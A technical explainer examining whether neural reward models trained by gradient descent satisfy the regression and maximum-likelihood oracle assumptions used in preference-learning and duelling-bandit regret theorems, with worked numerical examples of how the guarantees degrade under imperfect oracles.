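# Can reward networks trained by gradient descent serve as the oracles assumed in preference-learning theory?

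## Reward networks, preference data and the idea of an oracle

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices between options. Much of its theory assumes an oracle, a subroutine that fits a reward or preference function to the data with a stated guarantee. The theorems don't specify how to build it. In practice, engineers use a neural network trained by gradient descent, but there is no proof that such training meets the guarantee for neural networks in general.

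In a simple preference-learning task, a person types a question, a system displays two answers, and the person clicks on the better one. Each click adds one entry to a dataset, consisting of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, with no grade for either answer. From many clicks, the system has to estimate how good each answer is, including answers that nobody has compared yet, and then choose good answers.

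In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons of video instead of text. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers trained one neural network on these comparisons to produce a reward, and a second to act in ways that earned it.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss

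To learn from clicks one needs a rule that connects hidden rewards to visible choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, a) for the reward of answer a to prompt x. The model sets

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a larger gap moves it further from one half. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, rewards of 101.0 and 100.2 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, so no amount of comparison data can determine the zero point of the scale.

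Maximum likelihood fits the model by choosing the r that makes the observed clicks most probable. This is the same as minimizing the total logistic loss, to which each comparison contributes −log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the predicted reward of the winner minus that of the loser. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this method as the standard way to build a reward model for a language model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as the default.

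Suppose the true rewards of two answers are 1.0 and 0.2. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so people pick the better answer 69 times in 100. A predictor that knows the true rewards pays 0.37 when the better answer wins and 1.17 when it loses, or 0.62 on average. It keeps paying that forever, because the clicks themselves are noisy. Here is how it compares with two worse predictors on the same pair:

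| Predicted gap | Predicted chance that the better answer wins | Average loss | Excess over the true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the truth) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0 (a coin flip) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 3.0 (overconfident) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.36 |

The overconfident predictor ranks the two answers correctly and agrees with exactly as many clicks as the true model does, but its loss is much larger than a coin flip's. A predictor can therefore pick winners accurately without being close to the true probabilities, and the theorems mostly require closeness. The excess loss in the last column is a better guide to closeness than the raw loss, since a raw loss of 0.62 could mean a perfect fit to noisy people or a bad fit to consistent ones.

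### What training does, and why it comes without a promise

A reward network is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. It alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, and the weights, of which there may be billions, determine which function the network computes. Gradient descent finds weights by repeatedly computing how the loss would change with each weight and moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent estimates that direction from a small random batch of comparisons instead of the whole dataset, so each step takes little computation but is a little erratic.

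For the pair above, each step pushes the gap in favour of the winning answer, with a force equal to the probability that the network had given to the other outcome. At the true gap of 0.8, the better answer wins 69% of the time, and each win pushes the gap up with force 0.31. It loses 31% of the time, and each loss pushes the gap down with force 0.69. These pushes cancel on average, so the gap hovers around its true value, although every click still moves it.

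The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−d)), is convex in the reward gap d, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Its second derivative, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), is always positive, so the curve has no suboptimal local minima. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the gap is linear in the weights, and the loss is convex in them too. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes then provably approaches the lowest achievable loss.

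A network loses this convexity because its layers multiply weights together. The smallest example is a network with two weights, v and w, whose predicted gap is the product v·w, fitted to a single comparison. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give a gap of 4 and a loss of 0.018. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A convex loss could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is nonconvex in the weights, even though it remains convex in the score. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so a run that starts there never moves, and its loss stays at 38 times the loss at (2, 2).

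Nobody initializes a real network at zero, so the toy example is limited evidence about real networks. It does show that the convexity proof no longer applies. Large networks still routinely train well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, is organized around four questions, one of which is why gradient methods find useful solutions in nonconvex systems with more weights than the data seems to require.

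### Function classes and realizability

The guarantees in the theory are always relative to a function class F, the set of candidate reward or preference functions. For a reward network, F contains every function the architecture can compute as its weights vary. Some such restriction is unavoidable. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that, without assumptions, a learner needs about as many examples as there are possible inputs.

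Realizability is the assumption that the true function f* belongs to F. Under this assumption, predicting well and finding f* become the same task. Foster and Rakhlin show that the expected excess logarithmic loss then equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between the predicted and true probabilities. The last column of the table above gives this divergence.

Realizability can fail for reasons unrelated to network size. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since human raters still make mistakes when one option is far better. If that is right, and three options have rewards of 0, 3 and 6, each of the top two beats the one just below it about 91% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce those two figures imply that the top option beats the bottom one 99% of the time, but random answers lower the actual figure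 to about 95%. No assignment of scores therefore fits all three pairs. Christiano and colleagues built the 10% into their model, which restores realizability only if the 10% is correct.

Even if realizability holds, having enough data doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can find the right function. Imagine a network with 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so that the class F contains 2^1000 functions. For maximum likelihood over a finite class, Foster and Rakhlin give an error bound of order log|F| / T after T comparisons. Here log|F| is only about 693, so the problem is statistically easy: 100,000 comparisons bring the bound to about 0.007, up to constants. But the bound applies to the function in F that fits the data best, and no computer could try all 2^1000 candidates to find it. In general, finding it would require a more efficient search, and the bound doesn't show whether one exists.

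### Two kinds of regret

The word regret appears in this literature for two quantities, and confusing them makes the theorems unreadable.

Prediction regret measures the fit. Comparisons arrive one at a time, and the predictor outputs a probability before each click. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single function in F. The irreducible loss from noisy clicks is in both totals, so it cancels.

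Decision regret is the total shortfall of the learner's choices against the best options it could have picked. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) studies a setting very close to the task with two answers. In each round, the learner sees a context, picks two options for a duel, and observes only which one won. The paper's version of decision regret measures how strongly a rival who knew the true preferences could beat the learner's picks.

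Low prediction regret does not guarantee low regret in reward, or the reverse. Suppose the example had a third answer with reward 2.0, but the system kept displaying only the answers with rewards 1.0 and 0.2. Its predictions about that pair could be perfect, giving it zero prediction regret, yet it would lose an average of 1.4 in reward per displayed answer in every round because it never tries the best answer. The overconfident predictor from the table, by contrast, has a large prediction regret but would still choose correctly between the original two answers. To turn good predictions into good decisions, a learner also needs a rule for exploring. Most of the theorems in this area are about designing such rules, and they assume good predictions.

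### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner must return a member of F, while an improper learner may return any predictor that competes with the best member of F. For instance, averaging the probabilities of two Bradley-Terry models generally produces a predictor that is not a Bradley-Terry model.

Improper methods can guarantee much lower regret than proper ones. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, studied online prediction with the logistic loss and linear scores, where d is the number of features, B limits the size of the weights and n is the number of rounds. Among proper methods, gradient descent guarantees a prediction regret of order B√n, and earlier work had shown that growth like √n is unavoidable for proper methods once B reaches the order of log n. Their improper method averages the predicted probabilities of every linear predictor, weighting each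 by how well it has done so far, and guarantees regret of order d·log(Bn). With 10 features, B = 20 and a million rounds, the bounds are roughly 20,000 for gradient descent and 170 for the improper method, ignoring constants.

The loss is convex when scores are linear, so nonconvexity does not contribute to this gap. Foster and colleagues prove that their method runs in polynomial time but concede that it is too slow to be practical, and *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) describes its running time as prohibitive.

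Training a single network is proper learning with respect to its architecture, because the result lies in F whatever the final weights. Training an ensemble is usually improper, because an average of several networks, such as the one Christiano and colleagues used for reward, is generally a function that no single network of the same size computes. The distinction matters most for hardness proofs. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, point out that proper learning is NP-hard for many classes, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. They add that researchers consider a proof of NP-hardness unlikely for improper learning. A proof that the best member of F cannot be found efficiently therefore does not rule out efficiently finding a good predictor outside F.

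### Why theorists use oracles

Sorting is a common example of a subroutine that programmers use without thinking about how it works. A programmer who wants the median of a million numbers calls a library routine to sort them and takes the middle entry. The argument that the program is correct assumes only that the routine returns the list in order, and the argument that it is fast relies on an assumption about the routine's running time. Neither argument depends on which sorting method the library uses.

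Theorists call this kind of construction a reduction when the problems are harder. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) describes a reduction as solving a complex problem by solving simpler ones, and notes that in easy cases people call this programming. Its standard example sorts items into k categories by training k yes-or-no predictors, one per category. If those predictors have an average error rate of ε, the combined system's error rate is at most (k − 1)ε. With ten categories and an average error rate of 1%, that bound is 9%. Making the simple predictors more accurate lowers the bound without requiring a new proof.

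In preference learning, an oracle also lets a theorist separate the general machine learning problem of fitting a rich function class from the task-specific problem of deciding which two answers to display next. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, use an oracle to choose among options whose rewards the learner observes directly. They mention neural networks as a possible function class and suggest that in practice one can use whatever regression method works best as the oracle.

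Unlike a sorting routine, which is proven to work on every list, a regression oracle for networks has no general proof of correctness. Rohatgi and Foster acknowledge that access to an oracle is an assumption, based on the working belief, drawn from experience with supervised learning, that gradient descent finds good minimizers. Theorists call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it is correct and fast given the oracle. Rohatgi and Foster count each oracle call as taking only as long as writing down the query, however long a real computer would need to answer it.

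Before Saha and Krishnamurthy's work, theorists knew one algorithm for the duelling problem they study that had the best possible regret but was impractically slow, and another that was tractable but had worse regret. Under realizability, Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm achieves the best possible rate in polynomial time, assuming an oracle for regression over F. Whether this solves the problem in practice depends on what one believes about the oracle.

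The first question is whether gradient training of a reward network meets the assumption, and if so, for which networks and which data. The second is how much of the guarantee on decisions still holds if training falls short by a given amount. The third is whether proving an algorithm efficient by assuming an oracle removes the computational difficulty or moves it into the oracle.

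## What the theorems require of the oracle

Most theorems about learning from comparisons assume an oracle for online regression, offline regression or maximum likelihood. These assumptions differ in the data the oracle must handle and in whether it must find the best-fitting function or only predict well, so a reward network might satisfy one assumption but not another.

### Online regression

Saha and Krishnamurthy code the outcome y of a comparison as 1 if the first option wins and −1 if it loses. The function f*(x, a, b) is the average outcome, which equals twice the probability that a beats b, minus one. If a beats b 69% of the time, f* = 0.38. The class F of candidate functions may include circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no reward function can produce. A reward network fits this framework by predicting 2σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) − 1.

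In round t the oracle receives an input z_t, consisting of a context and two options. It outputs a prediction ŷ_t and then sees the outcome y_t. The assumption is that for every sequence of inputs and outcomes,

Σ_t (ŷ_t − y_t)² − min_{f in F} Σ_t (f(z_t) − y_t)² ≤ Reg(T),

where the learner knows Reg(T) in advance and Reg(T) grows more slowly than T.

This bound involves no probabilities, and it must hold even if an opponent who has seen every earlier prediction picks the next input and outcome. However, the oracle doesn't have to find the best function in F, or even use a function in F.

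The theorem requires such a strong guarantee because the learner's own actions produce the data. Foster and Rakhlin point out that data from early actions trains the oracle, whose predictions then determine later actions. If contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, their analysis no longer requires the guarantee to hold for arbitrary contexts, but it must still hold for adaptively chosen actions.

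#### From prediction regret to distance from f*

Realizability turns small prediction regret into small distance from f*. Write y_t = f*(z_t) + ξ_t, where the noise ξ_t averages to zero given everything that happened before the click. Expanding the squares gives

(ŷ_t − y_t)² − (f*(z_t) − y_t)² = (ŷ_t − f*(z_t))² − 2ξ_t(ŷ_t − f*(z_t)).

The oracle commits to ŷ_t before the click, so the factor multiplying ξ_t in the last term doesn't depend on the noise, and the term averages to zero. Summed over rounds, the expected excess loss over f* therefore equals the expected total squared distance from f*. Since f* belongs to F, the best function in F has a total loss no higher than that of f*, so the excess over f* is at most Reg(T). Hence

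E[Σ_t (ŷ_t − f*(z_t))²] ≤ Reg(T).

The pair with f* = 0.38 illustrates the identity. Because every outcome is 1 or −1, even predicting 0.38 gives an average squared loss of 0.86 per round. Predicting 0 gives 1.00, and predicting 0.9 gives 1.13. These losses exceed 0.86 by 0.14 and 0.27, which are the squares of the two predictions' distances from f*, 0.38 and 0.52.

Saha and Krishnamurthy state the inequality without the expectation and without a proof, calling it well known. As written, their claim is slightly too strong, because the noise terms need not cancel in any single run. Foster and Rakhlin prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, with 2Reg(T) + 16 log(2/δ) on the right-hand side. Using their version changes the constants in the final theorem but not its rate.

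Square loss isn't essential either. Foster and Rakhlin note that regret in another strongly convex loss, such as logarithmic loss, gives the same kind of distance bound. For logarithmic loss, this follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two win probabilities p and q is at least 2(p − q)². If the oracle's regret in logarithmic loss is at most R, its expected total squared error in probability is at most R/2. Logarithmic loss, which engineers already use for reward networks, is therefore suitable, and the open question is whether training achieves the required regret.

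#### The guarantee on decisions

The duelling algorithm, MinMaxDB, is based on SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin designed for rewards that the learner observes directly. SquareCB gives each action other than the predicted best a probability that shrinks the further its predicted reward falls below the best, and gives the remaining probability to the predicted best. MinMaxDB draws both options independently from one distribution, chosen so that no rival option has a large predicted advantage and no option becomes too rare.

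With K options, this rule guarantees that in every round

decision regret ≤ (γ/4) × (expected squared distance from f*) + 5K/γ,

where γ, which must be at least 2K, controls how strongly the learner favours predicted winners. The inequality holds for any predictions and any true preferences, whatever F looks like. All of the generalizing from past comparisons to new ones happens inside the oracle.

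The oracle assumption enters the proof at the next step. Summing over T rounds and replacing the total squared distance with Reg(T) bounds the decision regret by γReg(T)/4 + 5KT/γ. Setting γ = √(20KT/Reg(T)) makes the two terms equal and gives the theorem of Saha and Krishnamurthy:

decision regret ≤ √(5·K·T·Reg(T)), for T ≥ 4K·Reg(T).

Setting γ requires knowing Reg(T) in advance. The condition on T does not weaken the result, because for shorter runs the formula exceeds T, the largest possible regret. The corresponding bound for SquareCB, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is 4√(KT·Reg(T)) + 8√(KT log(2/δ)).

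The oracle rates that Saha and Krishnamurthy list give the following bounds for ten options and a million rounds, with the constants hidden in the gradient descent rate set to one.

| Class and oracle | Reg(T) | Value of Reg(T) | Bound on decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 features, Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster (an online form of least squares) | d log(T/d) | 115 | 76,000 |
| Linear, online gradient descent | √T | 1,000 | 224,000 |
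| Finite, 2^1000 functions, exponential weights | 2 log\|F\| | 1,386 | 263,000 |

In this table, gradient descent is a proven oracle only for linear functions. Its decision regret grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T, but the rate doesn't depend on the number of features.

For the finite class, exponential weights keeps a separate weight for every function in F, so it is no more practical than trying all 2^1000 candidates. In *Bypassing the Monster*, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) make this objection to online oracles in general, arguing that the known online method for arbitrary finite classes takes time of order |F| per round and that efficient methods exist only for specific classes.

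#### A weaker version that is still enough

Both proofs use the regret assumption only to obtain the distance bound. Saha and Krishnamurthy remark that their theorem formally needs only this bound, and Foster and Rakhlin offer it as an alternative assumption. With this alternative, inputs may still depend on everything that came before, but outcomes must come from f* plus noise instead of from an opponent. A convergence proof for a network could establish the bound directly, without showing that the network handles arbitrary outcomes.

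This helps, for example, with models that pass a linear score through a fixed increasing function, such as the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards. For these models, Foster and Rakhlin show that the GLMtron algorithm satisfies the distance bound with Reg(T) of order √T. A variant that also uses curvature information achieves order d log T / κ², where κ is the smallest slope of the increasing function over the range of scores.

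κ matters for preference data because the logistic function flattens as the reward gap grows, with a slope of 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.045 at a gap of 3. When one option nearly always wins, each click gives little information about the size of the gap. Decision regret depends on the square root of Reg(T), so it contains a factor of 1/κ, which is 4 if all gaps are near zero and 22 if they can reach 3.

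### Offline regression

Engineers usually train a reward network on a batch of comparisons, then leave it unchanged while they use it. Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm FALCON works with an oracle trained and used this way. Like SquareCB, FALCON assumes that the learner observes the reward of each chosen action.

FALCON divides the rounds into epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each epoch, the oracle fits a function to the earlier data. The learner then applies SquareCB's action rule to that fixed function until the epoch ends, with γ rising from epoch to epoch. Over a million rounds, FALCON requires about 20 fits, while SquareCB updates its oracle a million times. If the learner knows T from the start, a different schedule reduces FALCON's fits to five.

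#### Exact fits and good fits

The term "offline oracle" covers two assumptions. In the basic version of FALCON, it means a solver that takes any dataset and returns the function in F with the smallest total squared error. Given this solver and a finite class, Simchi-Levi and Xu prove decision regret of order √(KT log(|F| log T / δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the best possible rate up to a tiny factor. For a network, the solver would have to find the exact global minimum of the squared error.

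Their general version accepts any regression procedure with a bound on its error. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, write the condition as follows. Given n independent samples from a distribution D, the oracle returns a function f̂ in F such that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant,

E_D[(f̂(x, a) − f*(x, a))²] ≤ Err(n, δ).

This condition doesn't include training loss. A network that stops short of the minimum loss qualifies if its error on new samples from D stays within the bound, so Err must account for any optimization error. Overfitting may disqualify even a network that reaches the minimum.

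With K actions, decision regret is then of order T√(K·Err), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the class F is finite and least squares is solved exactly, Err is of order log|F|/n, which recovers the √(KT log|F|) rate. Keeping average regret near 0.05 per round with ten actions requires an Err of about 0.00025, ignoring constants. This corresponds to a typical prediction error of 0.016 on rewards between 0 and 1.

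#### Where the proof uses the condition

The predictor is fixed within an epoch, so the learner's action probabilities for each context are fixed too. If contexts come independently from one distribution, the data from that epoch are independent samples, and the offline guarantee applies to a function fit to them. Qin and Zhang fit each new function only to data from the previous epoch.

The guarantee bounds the average error over the actions that the old policy chose, but the new policy may prefer other actions. If the old policy took an action with probability p in some context, the squared error on that action can be as large as the average squared error in that context divided by p. For example, if the average is 0.0001 and the old policy gave a certain answer 1% of the time, the squared error on that answer could be 0.01. Its predicted reward could then be wrong by 0.1, ten times the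 root-mean-square error.

SquareCB's proof treats every round separately, so this problem does not arise. Simchi-Levi and Xu had to track how exploration in early epochs improves choices in later ones. They could do this because the action rule explores promising actions more often than poor ones. Qin and Zhang express this as two properties of the learner's distribution in each context. The distribution's predicted reward is close to the maximum, and it samples every alternative often enough to evaluate it, sampling those that look better more often.

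Their algorithm, OE2D, extends the approach to some very large action sets, for which √K bounds are useless. K is 10 for a system choosing among ten drafted answers, but astronomically large for one that can write any answer. In the general case, OE2D has to measure how well one distribution of actions covers another by searching over pairs of functions in F for the worst disagreement. Qin and Zhang warn that this search can require a lot of computation for general classes. They avoid it by using simple upper bounds where the problem has suitable structure, such as when rewards are linear in known features within each context.

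#### The price of fitting in batches

FALCON requires contexts drawn from a single fixed distribution. If users ask about cooking in one epoch and tax law in the next, a small average error on the cooking questions doesn't guarantee a small error on the tax law questions. An online oracle's guarantee covers both kinds of questions, in whatever order they arrive.

Qin and Zhang slightly relax the requirement that contexts be drawn independently from one distribution. If no context is more than A times as likely in any round as under some base distribution, their regret bound grows by a factor of A^(3/2), or about 2.8 for A = 2. To their knowledge, this is the first guarantee for an offline-oracle algorithm without that requirement.

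Foster and Rakhlin suggest that online and offline oracles are incomparable, while Simchi-Levi and Xu describe the online oracle as a much stronger assumption. They disagree mostly because "offline oracle" can mean either an exact solver or a method that returns a function with small average error. An online oracle can't replace an exact solver, because it never has to produce an exact minimizer. But it can produce a function with small average error if we run it on n independent samples and average the n predictors it used along the way. Because the square is convex, the expected squared error of the average is at most Reg(n)/n. The average may lie outside F, though, and then it wouldn't meet Qin and Zhang's definition as written. No comparable general method turns an offline oracle into an online one that works when an opponent chooses the data.

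These offline theorems assume observed rewards, so none of them directly covers duels with a general reward network. Qin and Zhang credit Saha and Schapire (2025) with finding similar exploration distributions for contextual duels, in settings with discrete actions and linear rewards.

### Maximum likelihood

Theorems about reinforcement learning from preferences often assume a maximum-likelihood oracle instead. Given comparisons with outcomes o_1 to o_n, it returns the f in F that maximizes

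L(f) = Σ_i log P_f(o_i),

where P_f(o_i) is the probability that f assigns to the observed outcome. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the same problem as ordinary reward-network training, except that the oracle always reaches the global optimum.

#### A fixed dataset and linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a fixed dataset and a reward that is linear in d known features. Let ℓ be the average logistic loss, θ* the true weights, θ̂ the minimizer and Δ = θ̂ − θ*. Exact optimization gives the inequality that starts the proof:

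ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ*).

The loss also curves upward, at a rate of at least κ, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed reward gaps. This gives

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ*) + ∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖²,

where ‖Δ‖² is the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps over the dataset. Combining the two inequalities leaves (κ/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)·Δ. At the true weights the gradient consists only of noise from the clicks, so the right-hand side is at most of order √(d/n)·‖Δ‖. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ shows that the typical error in a reward gap is of order √(d/n)/κ.

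The oracle's exactness matters only in the first inequality, which requires that the learned reward function fit the data at least as well as the true one, even if it isn't a perfect optimum. With linear rewards, standard solvers get close enough. For a network, the first inequality needs separate evidence, and the second can fail because the loss may not curve upward in the weights.

A small ‖Δ‖ shows only that predictions are accurate for pairs like those in the dataset. An answer that rarely appeared in comparisons can receive a high estimated reward by chance, and a policy that maximizes the estimated reward will choose it. Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing greedily by the maximum-likelihood estimate can fail for this reason. They instead build a confidence set of plausible weights around the estimate and choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over that set. With linear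 rewards, the worst case equals the predicted value minus a penalty for poor coverage, so the method needs no extra search over reward functions.

#### Searching over a confidence set

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, let the learner collect its own comparisons. One of their algorithms keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum:

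B = {f in F : L(f) ≥ max_{g in F} L(g) − β}.

The learner then jointly chooses a policy, a reward function from the set, and a model of the environment to make the policy's predicted value as high as possible. If the prediction is accurate, the policy is good, and if not, trying the policy gives the learner information.

For a finite class F, setting β = log(|F|/δ) keeps the true function f* in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. Under the true preferences, the probability of the data under a wrong f, divided by its probability under f*, averages one. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds |F|/δ with probability at most δ/|F|. Summing this bound over F gives a probability of at most δ that any function beats f* by more than log(|F|/δ) in log-likelihood. For the class of 2^1000 functions and δ = 0.01, β is about 698. The argument also holds when the learner chooses each comparison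 based on earlier ones, whereas the offline regression oracle requires independent data.

This approach requires two exact computations. The first is maximizing L, which ordinary training attempts. The second is finding the most promising policy and reward function among all those that fit nearly as well as the maximizer. Ordinary training doesn't attempt this search, which for a network has a nonconvex objective and a nonconvex constraint.

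Confidence sets don't guarantee low regret for every class, even if an oracle performs both computations. In the setting with observed rewards, Foster and Rakhlin note that standard methods of this type can have regret proportional to |F| instead of its logarithm. Avoiding this requires strong assumptions on F, such as a bounded eluder dimension, which measures how often a function that fits all the earlier data can still be wrong on a new input. They add that such a bound is essentially known only for linear models, generalized linear models and classes with few possible inputs. The theory would therefore not guarantee low regret for networks even with a perfect maximum-likelihood solver.

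*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei et al., 2025) replaces the confidence set with one extra term in the loss. When the learner collects new comparisons, this term favours reward functions under which some policy could achieve a high value. When the dataset is fixed, the term's sign flips, which makes the learner cautious. This removes the constrained search, but the analysis still assumes that the reward function exactly minimizes the combined loss.

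Many papers assume an exact solver without comment, by writing "argmin" in the algorithm. Nika and colleagues (2024) state the assumption explicitly in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They compare reward-model training with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their first bounds assume an oracle that solves each optimization problem exactly, and they analyse approximate optimization separately. The rewards in their comparison are linear, so an exact solver is easy to approximate.

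### The assumptions compared

| | Online regression | Offline regression | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Any sequence; in the weaker version, any inputs with outcomes from f* | Independent samples from one distribution | Outcomes from f*; a fixed dataset or adaptively chosen comparisons |
| Loss | Square, or another strongly convex loss | Square in basic FALCON; any method with a bound on squared error in the general version | Logarithmic, which is the logistic loss under Bradley-Terry |
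| Exactness | Total loss within Reg(T) of the best function in F | Exact in basic FALCON; small error on new samples in the general version | Exact maximizer, in some algorithms with an exact search over a confidence set |
| May the predictor lie outside F? | Yes | Not in Qin and Zhang's definition | No |
| Efficient oracle for finite classes | Only if F is small enough to list | Only if F is small enough to list, unless it has special structure | Only if F is small enough to list, unless it has special structure |
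| Efficient oracle for linear classes | Yes: Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster or gradient descent | Yes: least squares | Yes: convex optimization |

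## How the guarantees degrade when the oracle is imperfect

A trained network is unlikely to meet an oracle assumption exactly, but most of the proofs still give a bound when it falls short. These proofs depend on the oracle only through a single quantity, and the bound weakens as that quantity gets worse. For the regression algorithms it is the total squared distance from f*, and for maximum likelihood it is the log-likelihood relative to f*. The numerical examples below omit constant factors unless stated otherwise.

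### Errors that never shrink

Suppose a reward network's predictions keep a mean squared distance e from f*, however many comparisons it receives. Training may always stall at the same quality, or the architecture may be unable to represent f*. The total squared distance after T rounds is then eT. Putting Reg(T) = eT into the duelling bound √(K·T·Reg(T)) gives

√(K·T·eT) = √(Ke)·T,

which grows in proportion to T. With K = 10 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.32 per round at any T.

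A network with this error might seem accurate. Since f* runs from −1 to 1, a squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.05 in win probability, such as predicting 74% when the true figure is 69%. Restoring the constant √5 from Saha and Krishnamurthy's theorem raises the regret bound to 0.71 per round, out of a maximum possible regret of 1. With ten options, the theorem guarantees nothing once the typical error in win probability reaches seven percentage points.

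If the oracle's total regret over 10,000 rounds is 10, the bound is 1,000 in total, or 0.1 per round. The per-round bound keeps falling as the number of rounds grows, provided the oracle's total regret stays at 10. The table gives the per-round bound for ten options.

| Total squared error | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per round, forever | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
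| Grows like √T | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Stays at 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The error therefore has to go to zero, but it can do so slowly. If the squared error in round t falls like t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, decision regret over T rounds grows like T^(1 − a/2), so the average regret per round still goes to zero.

A small average error can cause a loss nearly as large as the bound. For example, a learner might choose among ten options with observed rewards, nine worth 0.5 and one worth 0.82, using a network that always scores all ten at 0.5. SquareCB then picks each option a tenth of the time. The network is wrong by 0.32 in one round out of ten, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The learner loses 0.32 in each of the other nine rounds, or 0.29 per round on average, which is close to the bound of 0.32. The factor √K appears because the average error over K options can be small even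 when the error on one of them is much larger.

However, an algorithm can still perform well when its bound is weak. The overconfident predictor from the first section has a squared error of 0.27, far above the 0.1 at which the two-option bound stops guaranteeing anything. Yet a learner that follows this predictor will nearly always display the better answer, because the bound allows for the worst possible placement of the errors, and errors that don't change the ranking do little harm.

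Foster and Rakhlin analyze the case where F doesn't contain the true reward function but has a member within ε of it everywhere. SquareCB's bound then gains a term of order ε√K·T, which is the linear bound above with e = ε². Simchi-Levi and Xu get the same term for FALCON by adding ε² to the oracle's error bound. In general, no algorithm can remove this term. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) cites a lower bound by Lattimore and colleagues showing that, for linear rewards with d features, regret must grow at least like ε√d·T.

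Requiring a close fit everywhere is strict. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) notes that the worst-case misfit can be arbitrarily large even in fairly benign examples. Foster and colleagues average the squared misfit over the contexts that arise, using the action with the largest misfit in each. Suppose the best function in F is off by 1 in 1% of contexts and exact in the rest. The worst-case ε is 1, which makes the ten-option bound useless. The averaged ε is 0.1, the square root of 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.32 per round.

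### Exploration set for the wrong error

The calculations so far assume that the learner knows its oracle's error and sets the exploration parameter γ to match. Before tuning, and without constants, the bound is

KT/γ + γ·Reg(T).

The best choice is γ = √(KT/Reg(T)), but with a network, the learner has to guess Reg(T). The table shows how that guess affects the bound when K = 10 and T = 100,000, where regret can't exceed 100,000.

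| Guessed Reg | True Reg | γ | KT/γ | γ·Reg | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 316 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,300 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 316 | 3,200 | 316,000 | 319,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 32,000 | 300 | 32,000 |

Guessing an error of 10 when the truth is 1,000 makes the bound vacuous, while the right γ would have given 63,000. A guess that is wrong by a factor c in either direction multiplies the bound by (√c + 1/√c)/2, or about 5 when c is 100. Underestimating the error is more dangerous in this example, because guessing 1,000 when the truth is 10 gives a bound of 32,000, which is still informative.

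SquareCB chooses an option whose predicted reward is 0.5 below the best with probability 1/(K + 0.5γ), which is 3.9% at γ = 32 and 0.6% at γ = 316. If the network undervalues that option, the overconfident setting, γ = 316, yields about a sixth as much data that could correct the mistake.

Noisy clicks make it hard for the learner to start with a low guess and double it whenever the observed error is too large. An average squared loss of 0.87 could come from a perfect predictor on a pair with f* = 0.36, or from a predictor that is off by 0.1 on a pair with f* = 0.38. Foster and colleagues raise this problem for misfit, which does not appear to be estimable without the true function.

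Training a rival network can give a lower bound on the first network's error, but not an upper bound. On fresh data, the difference between the two networks' average squared losses estimates the difference between their squared distances from f*. If the rival's loss is lower by 0.03, the first network's squared distance from f* is at least about 0.03, but it could be much larger if both networks are poor.

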